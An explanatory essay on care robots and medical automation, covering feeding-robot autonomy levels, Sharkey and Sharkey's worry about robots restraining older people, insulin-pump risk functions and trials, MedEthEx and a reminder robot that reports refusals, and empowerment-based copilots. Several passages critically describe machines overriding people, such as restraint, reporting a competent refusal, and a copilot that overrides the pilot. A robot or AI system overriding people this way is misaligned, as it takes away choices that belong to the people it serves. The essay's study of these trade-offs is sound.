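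Participants had no significant preference between the versions. They agreed that low autonomy took more effort than a fully automatic version they had tried earlier, but letting the robot make one of the three choices didn't noticeably reduce the effort. On average, they said they would tolerate error rates of about 30% in picking up food and about 25% in bringing it to the mouth.

With so few people, the lack of a clear preference could mean that users don't care or that opposite preferences cancelled out. One man with a very high spinal injury wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another liked automation but wanted the robot to ask him what to do after a failure. Even the low-autonomy version automated most of the task. One participant, who owned a robot arm without any automation, said that eating one piece of fruit with it took him about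 45 minutes, while the trials took a minute and a half on average. For someone who operates a screen by sipping and puffing on a tube, every extra choice is a burden, so designers can't assume that giving users more control is always kinder.

*Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes a small experiment with an assistive arm in which patients preferred manual control to an automatic mode, although it took more work. When they controlled the arm themselves, their satisfaction hardly depended on how well they did, but when the arm acted alone, their satisfaction was very sensitive to its errors. People may forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. If so, an automatic mode could make fewer mistakes than manual control and still satisfy its users less.

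Recent feeding robots let people change the level of help during a meal. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), six people used a robot to feed themselves food of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One user then took the robot home for five days and ate ten meals with it. When problems arose that the designers hadn't planned for, users got past them by taking more control. The benefit also depended on the setting. In the 2020 study, for example, people preferred voice commands when they ate alone but a screen when they had company, partly because the robot's speech interrupted the conversation.

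### Robots that restrain people

A feeding robot that stops can annoy its user, but a robot that stops a person from moving is more serious. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that this could become "a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics" in *Granny and the robots* and, at greater length, in a later book chapter, *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012). They begin the chapter by observing that a straitjacket and a padded room would keep almost anyone physically safe. Safety therefore can't be a carer's only goal.

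They then build their argument in small steps. A robot that watches an older person at home could learn to recognize dangers, such as a cooker left on. It could warn the person and, if that failed, turn the cooker off. It might next take matches out of the person's hand, or gently hold someone about to climb on a chair. Each step seems reasonable after the last. But the same robot could also take away a bottle of alcohol in case the person got drunk and fell, or high-calorie food in case they became obese.

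A slippery slope argument has to explain why people won't stop halfway. Sharkey and Sharkey expect commercial pressure to lead to robots that can supervise people for longer while carers are away. A company judged only on accidents would also have reason to keep adding to the list of dangers the robot guards against.

The chapter's main objection is that robots can't be trusted to recognize danger. They follow rules well but are poor at understanding social situations or predicting what people intend, and programmers can't foresee every case. Machines have become far better at interpreting scenes since 2012, so this objection is weaker now. But even if a robot is right about the calories in a doughnut, that doesn't entitle it to take the doughnut away.

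Sharkey and Sharkey accept that some cases favour restraint. If a robot could stop someone from walking into heavy traffic, it is hard to say that it shouldn't. The threshold formula, c/(rL), helps explain why this case doesn't justify restraint in general. Suppose that holding her for a moment imposes a burden (c) of 0.1 and prevents 90% of serious injuries (r), each of which is a loss (L) of 100. The threshold is then 0.1/(0.9 × 100), or about one in 900. If stepping in front of a car leads to serious injury half the time, the case for stopping her is overwhelming. Even if nine out of ten stops were mistakes, the average risk at each stop would be 5%, still far above the threshold.

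Now suppose climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard causes a serious injury once in 2,000 times. That is below the threshold, so the robot should leave her alone, however accurately it recognizes what she is doing. Grabbing someone who is already off balance could also cause the fall. Fetching the jar for her would be a less restrictive way to protect her. The figures in both examples are invented.

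The numbers also don't account for whether the person has chosen the risk. Someone who hasn't seen the car will probably be grateful for a two-second stop, and someone who has seen it can carry on afterwards, but a longer hold overrules that person's decision. The right response can also depend on facts that a camera can't detect. In the chapter's example of a drawer full of kitchen knives, it would be wrong for a carer to leap on an older person who opened the drawer, but if that person had severe suicidal tendencies, stepping in might be a duty.

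Danger to other people is a stronger reason for a physical stop than danger to the user. An anti-collision wheelchair restrains its driver, since it can stop her from going where she wants. Few people would object if it stopped short of another resident's legs, but the objection is much stronger if it stops because she might bump her own footrest on a wall.

*Granny and the robots* also gives an example of protection that left the person in charge. Researchers designed a smart home for one man with dementia after studying his habits and consulting his daughter and care workers. If he left the cooker or taps on for some time, the system turned them off, but he could override it. If he approached the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter's voice encouraging him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, it alerted staff instead of locking him in. He slept better and his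 continence improved. An override like this suits a cooker in his own flat better than a wheelchair in a crowded corridor, where other people would bear some of the risk.

Sharkey and Sharkey's most lasting worry is about procedure. Carers can already restrict people's liberty in some circumstances, but the law sets out how such decisions are made and checked. A robot that steered someone away from the front door every evening could confine her without anyone having decided to. The UK Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 on deprivation of liberty may have widened this gap. A robot could at least record every time it blocked or held someone, which human carers rarely do, so that a reviewer could ask whether each restraint was necessary.

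### What older people and carers want from robots

Most writing on care robots discusses what people ought to want. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and sorted their arguments into at least 60 broad ethical aspects. Many of these aspects can count both for and against using robots. For example, a robot can make someone less dependent on other people but more dependent on technology, which becomes a serious problem when the robot breaks down. The researchers deliberately didn't weigh the arguments against each other.

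*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* describes international focus groups in which older people and carers discussed situations where a robot's duties conflicted. Participants generally put autonomy first, except where safety was at risk. That exception could leave little room for autonomy, because almost any restriction in a care home can be described as a safety measure. Follow-up research could usefully examine how large the risk must be, and to whom, before people put safety first.

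The answer also depends on who is asked. In another study it describes, an older person needed fall detection in the bathroom but wanted the camera off. Medical staff leaned toward respecting that wish at once, while caregivers thought watching was part of their duty. Experts from the care and robot industries ranked technological innovation near the top of the social benefits of care robots, and autonomy lower. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, found similar tensions among older people, professional carers and relatives over robots that monitor someone at home.

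For many people with dementia, a relative has the final say on whether they may drive a wheelchair. The wheelchair researchers needed consent from substitute decision makers like these, and had trouble getting it for some residents who might have taken part. A son who worries about collisions and has never seen his mother use a joystick may well refuse, in which case she will never find out how much help she needs.

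## Insulin pumps and reminder robots that weigh more than one loss

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use the sugar in the blood. If they inject too little, their blood sugar stays high, which damages blood vessels over the years, and if they inject too much, it can fall low enough to cause unconsciousness or death. Engineers who design an automatic insulin pump therefore have to judge it by both harms, whereas hospitals have judged fall alarms by only one. The engineers have an advantage over the designers of alarms and cameras because both harms are medical and the same sensor measures both, so nobody has to file a separate report to record the second.

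### Why a pump can't just avoid lows

In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin estimates blood sugar every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, describes two delays that make it useful to predict blood sugar. The sensor measures the fluid between cells, where sugar usually lags behind the blood by 4 to 10 minutes, and insulin injected under the skin takes time to reach the bloodstream. Many systems therefore make these predictions with a mathematical model of the patient. A pump that holds only insulin can stop delivering it but can't reverse a dose already given.

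If engineers scored an insulin pump's controller only on low blood sugar readings, the best policy would be to give very little insulin. The controller would score almost perfectly while its user became seriously ill from high blood sugar. Doctors have faced the same trade-off between high and low blood sugar. A large American trial in the 1990s found that intensive insulin treatment reduced the long-term complications of diabetes but caused more episodes of severe low blood sugar.

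One early automatic feature addressed only low blood sugar, shutting off the pump to prevent it. That was reasonable because patients still chose their own doses and had good reason to avoid high blood sugar. A controller that takes over the dosing must also account for high blood sugar.

### One scale for highs and lows

Kovatchev's risk function scores both dangers on one scale. For a blood sugar reading G, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), it is

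f(G) = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]

r(G) = 10 × f(G)².

The logarithm corrects for a lopsided glucose scale. A report from the *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* notes that if the target is 100, a high of 300 is four times as far away as a low of 50. The constants stretch and shift the scale so that the extremes, 20 and 600, both score 100, and a reading of 112.5 scores zero. That reading is safe for someone with diabetes, but it is higher than a healthy person's fasting level.

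For a reading of 70, ln G is 4.248, which becomes 4.797 when raised to the power 1.084. Subtracting 5.381 and multiplying by 1.509 gives −0.88, and ten times the square of that is 7.8.

| Reading (mg/dL) | f | Risk score r |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.50 | 22.5 |
| 70 | −0.88 | 7.8 |
| 180 | +0.88 | 7.7 |

A reading of 70 therefore gets about the same risk score as one of 180, and a drop from 70 to 50 nearly triples the score. The sign of f shows whether a reading is low or high. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* uses the sign to define two averages over a set of readings, one for the risk from lows and one for the risk from highs.

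In this invented example, an insulin pump can aim for one of three glucose levels overnight, and the actual reading is equally likely to be 50 above or 50 below the target.

| Aim | Possible readings | Average risk from lows | Average risk from highs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 70 or 170 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| 140 | 90 or 190 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 170 | 120 or 220 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

A controller that penalized only low blood sugar would choose 170, though 300 would score no worse, and one that penalized only high blood sugar would choose 120. Minimizing the sum of the two penalties gives 140.

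That answer depends on how the function compares a high with a low. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* uses the sum of the two averages to judge an insulin controller that learns by trial and error. It also describes an alternative, the Magni function, which scores a reading of 70 at 22 and a reading of 180 at 3. On that scale the three aims average 12.1, 6.7 and 5.3, so 170, which has the lowest average, is the best choice. Both functions count highs and lows, but they would lead to different aims for the same child.

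Neither function includes the burden of the treatment itself, such as wearing the devices all day or waking to an alarm. Two pumps with identical readings get the same score, even if one wakes the family three times a night.

### What happened in trials with children

Kovatchev reports that this kind of risk analysis has entered the design of automated systems, though a commercial pump may use a different objective. *A Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (2020) tested a closed-loop system, in which sensor readings automatically control the insulin dose. The trial randomly assigned 101 children aged 6 to 13 to use either this system (78 children) or a pump and sensor without automatic control (23 children) for 16 weeks.

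| | Automated system | Pump and sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, before | 53% | 51% |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, during the trial | 67% | 55% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL (median) | 1.6% | 1.8% |

After adjustment, the automated system increased time in the target range by 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day (95% confidence interval 7 to 14 points). Children in both groups spent less than half an hour a day below 70, and nobody had a severe low. The system therefore reduced highs without a visible increase in lows. Tandem Diabetes Care, which makes insulin pumps, paid for part of the trial.

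The children on the automated system still spent roughly 31% of the day, or more than seven hours, above 180 mg/dL. The system may be too cautious about lows. Some highs may also be hard to avoid, because food can raise blood sugar faster than insulin under the skin can lower it, and a dose large enough to prevent every high could cause a dangerous low later. Time in range can't show which explanation matters more.

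*Closed-loop systems*, a review, lists similar results at other ages. Time in range rose by 12.4 points in a trial of 102 children aged 2 to 6, by 8.7 points in 74 children aged 1 to 7, and by 8.6 points in 37 adults aged 60 or over. Time spent low did not change significantly in any of these trials. Severe lows were too rare to compare. The trial of 2-to-6-year-olds, for example, had two with the automated system and one without it.

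### Who sets the target?

Many automated pumps let people adjust the glucose target. A family that has been through a frightening seizure may prefer a higher target and accept more time above 180 mg/dL. The setting lets patients build their own values into the pump's objective, much as a patient who fears a clot more than a bleed can lower the threshold for taking a blood thinner.

Many pumps also have an exercise mode, which temporarily raises the target. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so the same dose lowers glucose more. Suppose that in the earlier example exercise makes the lower reading 70 below the aim instead of 50. With the same risk function, the sums become 14.2 for an aim of 120, 8.7 for 140 and 8.1 for 170, so 170 is now the best choice. Someone usually has to switch the mode on before the exercise starts, because insulin already under the skin keeps working.

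Users can also override the system by giving themselves an extra dose or returning to manual control. This lets them account for things the sensor can't detect, such as an upcoming meal, but a mistaken extra dose can cause severely low blood sugar.

Parents make nearly all these choices for a six-year-old. It makes sense to hand them over gradually, because some mistakes are much worse than others. If a nine-year-old turns on exercise mode and then the football match is cancelled, she may have high readings for an hour or two. A wrong standing target can affect her for months, and a wrong dose can put her in danger the same evening. Parents could reasonably let her control exercise mode first and extra doses last.

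A fifteen-year-old may be glad of her pump but still object if her parents can follow its readings on a phone and her mother calls every time her glucose reaches 190 mg/dL. Agreeing to the treatment doesn't mean she has agreed to be watched. Like an older person with home sensors, she may want the alarm to alert her first, and her parents only if she doesn't respond.

### Scoring a refusal

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to score respect for a patient's refusal, which, unlike blood sugar, doesn't come as a number. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

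The program scores each action on three duties: preventing harm, providing benefit and respecting autonomy. Scores for the first two range from −2 to +2. On autonomy, trying again scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous if the person understands the situation sufficiently and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

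The researchers trained the program on four cases. The scores are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
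| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he wrongly believes he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery for a large facial growth, probably because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

For each case, the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It then uses inductive logic programming to look for minimum differences that fit every example. The rule it found is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or forgo a large benefit. These scores allow only 18 possible cases, and the rule also matched the ethicists' consensus on the other 14.

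Anderson and colleagues decided against giving each duty a weight and adding up the results, because they thought weights couldn't express how the duties relate. The training cases support this. Let h, b and a be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores higher only if 3a is greater than 4(h + b), so a must be more than 1.33 times (h + b). In the chemotherapy case, trying again scores higher only if a is less than h + b, so no weights can satisfy both conditions.

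But this conflict depends on the scoring scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +4 instead of +2, weights of 1, 1 and 1.8 would give the right answer in all four cases. Nobody can observe whether full autonomy is worth 2 or 4, so choosing the scale is an ethical judgment.

### When the robot calls a nurse

The Andersons put a rule of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot. According to Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the robot can walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the greatest benefit from taking it, and how long it would take for that harm to occur and that benefit to be lost. The robot updates its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient when its rule favours a reminder over silence, and notifies the overseer only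 when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a version of the rule that their software learned with the help of an ethicist. Harm and autonomy now run only from −1 to +1, and benefit from −2 to +2. Let H, B and A be the scores for notifying minus the scores for not notifying. Notifying is preferable if

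H ≥ 1, or B ≥ 3, or (H ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1).

In one of their scenarios, a robot reminds a resident of an assisted living facility to take his medicine while he is busy talking, and he says he'll take it later. At that point, waiting would make him only a little less comfortable. The scores below are chosen to fit the scenario.

| | Notify (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Don't notify | H, B, A |
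|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, 2, −2 |
| Second refusal, with severe pain likely soon | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | 2, 2, −2 |

After the first refusal, H is below 1, B is below 3 and A is below −1, so no part of the rule supports notifying. The robot accepts the postponement and continues its rounds. Later, the possible loss has grown enough for a second reminder. A doctor has indicated that the man will soon be in a lot of pain without the dose. The robot explains the problem to him, but he ignores it. H is now 2, so the first part of the rule applies and the robot fetches a nurse.

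Autonomy doesn't appear in that first part of the rule. Even if the man's refusal scored −100 against notifying, the robot would fetch the nurse. Under MedEthEx, by contrast, a fully autonomous refusal outweighs any harm. The Scientific American article assumes that the patient is adult and competent, but its version of the rule has no exception for a fully autonomous refusal. If a patient refused an antibiotic for religious reasons, a doctor who followed MedEthEx would therefore respect his decision, while the robot would report him.

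A report is much milder than forced treatment, and the nurse may accept the refusal. But the rule has only one degree of harm, so an aching knee and a likely stroke both score −1, and the robot can't wait longer before reporting a refusal that risks only an aching knee.

### Objections to the scores

The four answers used to train MedEthEx came from a book by two bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that an intuition is not an argument, and that irrelevant details of a situation can sway people's moral intuitions. They doubt that professional ethicists judge cases better than anyone else, but their evidence is indirect, because the review they cite mostly concerns whether ethicists behave better.

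The Andersons answer that experts agree about many ordinary cases, and that machines shouldn't act alone where experts disagree. In a test of rules learned in this way, ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to act in a case without a consensus, since not choosing is also a choice. If a man refuses his pills, for example, a robot can either fetch a nurse or leave, and its designers have to decide which it does by default.

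Patients have no part in this dispute. The ethicists, like the Melbourne committee that put a value on fall alarms, judged a burden that other people would bear. The overseer, not the patient, also enters the possible harms and benefits. A man who skips a pill because it makes him too drowsy to talk to his visitors has a good reason, but the robot has no score for it unless the overseer included one.

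Hooker and Kim also object to treating autonomy as a number. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison on false testimony to please its shareholders. If 10,000 shareholders gain one unit each, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh their gains. If there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. They see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more because more people would benefit from violating it.

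This is a good objection to adding up scores without a limit, but it is weaker against MedEthEx, which caps each score and doesn't add them together. A cap causes a different problem, because a harm beyond the top of the scale counts no more than one that just reaches it.

Hooker and Kim argue that notifying an overseer doesn't violate autonomy, because an action does so only if it interferes with something a person plans to do, and wanting the nurse not to know isn't a plan. If the patient would lose some privileges because of a report, the robot needs informed consent beforehand, and the patient must have a realistic alternative to consenting. They are right that the burden depends on what the staff do next, as it does with a bed alarm. But their definition leaves privacy out. If a report interferes with no plan and might help, their approach favours sending it, even if the patient strongly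 wanted to keep the refusal private.

The patient's competence will also often be in doubt. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes robots that could provide medication reminders and safety checks for people with mild cognitive impairment, which affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. Many people with the condition can make this decision but some can't, so the robot would need to assess each patient's competence or ask somebody who can.

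### Protecting a person's options

Another approach avoids scoring what a person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained software to keep a person's options open, without guessing the person's goal. They used a quantity called *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In the simplest case it is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could reach within a set time. Someone who could reach eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits, because 2³ is 8. Locking the doors to four of them reduces it to 2 bits. The software's objective is

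reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment,

where the ordinary reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c, which isn't the burden c of the threshold formula, sets how much options count.

Du and colleagues first tested this in a simulated grid where a helper could move the heavy blocks that trapped a person. When the person stood in the centre, a helper that guessed the goal from a short list succeeded in every trial if the list included the right goal. If it didn't, the person reached the goal in only 55% of trials, because the helper sometimes put a block on top of it. The helper that maximized empowerment succeeded in every trial, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the other helper's list included the right goal.

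They then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft in a video game while sharing control with a software copilot, as a user might with an intelligent wheelchair. Measuring empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the copilot used the spread of positions the craft could reach as a rough substitute. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one that ignored empowerment. They also rated their control higher with it, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

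When the researchers set c too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. Hovering keeps more options open than landing, because a craft in the air can still land anywhere. A care robot with the same fault might keep someone healthy enough to go out but never let them go.

Protecting one person's options can also take away someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one user can leave a bystander with less influence, so that different actions by the bystander all lead to the same result. In a care home, a robot might clear one resident's path by pushing a trolley in front of another resident's door.

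### Four objectives, one kitchen

Designers can combine protection and freedom in four ways. They can add up weighted losses, as in the sum of Kovatchev's two averages. They can minimize harm within a limit on restriction, or minimize restriction within a limit on harm. They can also reward the system for the options a person has, as Du and colleagues do. The Andersons' MedEthEx limits restriction by never challenging a fully autonomous refusal, and their reminder robot limits harm by always reporting a possible harm.

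An invented example shows how each can fail. A woman with memory problems loves to cook but sometimes forgets a pan on the stove. Her family is considering four plans. A serious burn or fire counts as a loss of 100.

| Plan | Chance of serious harm in a year | Burden | Total loss | Dishes she can choose from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks alone | 4% | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Cooks with a stove that turns itself off | 2% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
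| Cooks only when a carer is there | 1% | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Has the stove disconnected | 0.2% | 8 | 8.2 | 5 |

With her own values counted in full, the automatic stove is best. Each objective can choose something else.

| Objective | A setting that overprotects her | A setting that underprotects her |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of harm and burden | Her burden counts a tenth as much as it should: disconnects the stove | Her burden counts five times too much: lets her cook alone |
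| Least harm, with a limit on burden | Limit of 3: makes her wait for a carer | Limit of 0.4: lets her cook alone |
| Least burden, with a limit on harm | Limit of 1%: makes her wait for a carer | Limit of 5%: lets her cook alone |
| Most options | A delivery service offers 30 meals if the stove goes: disconnects it | No delivery service: lets her cook alone |

If the burden may be as high as 3, the second objective uses the whole allowance by making her wait for a carer, even though this adds 2.5 more burden than the automatic stove and prevents only one more point of expected harm. With a limit on harm, by contrast, extra safety counts for nothing once a plan is below the limit. Limits are still useful where people want a firm rule, such as a ban on robots holding anyone down, and a designer can combine a limit with a weighted sum.

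Counting options avoids having to quantify her burden, but it treats all options as equally good. Thirty delivered meals count for more than twelve she could cook, even if cooking was the part she enjoyed. Correcting this would require asking her how much each option matters to her.
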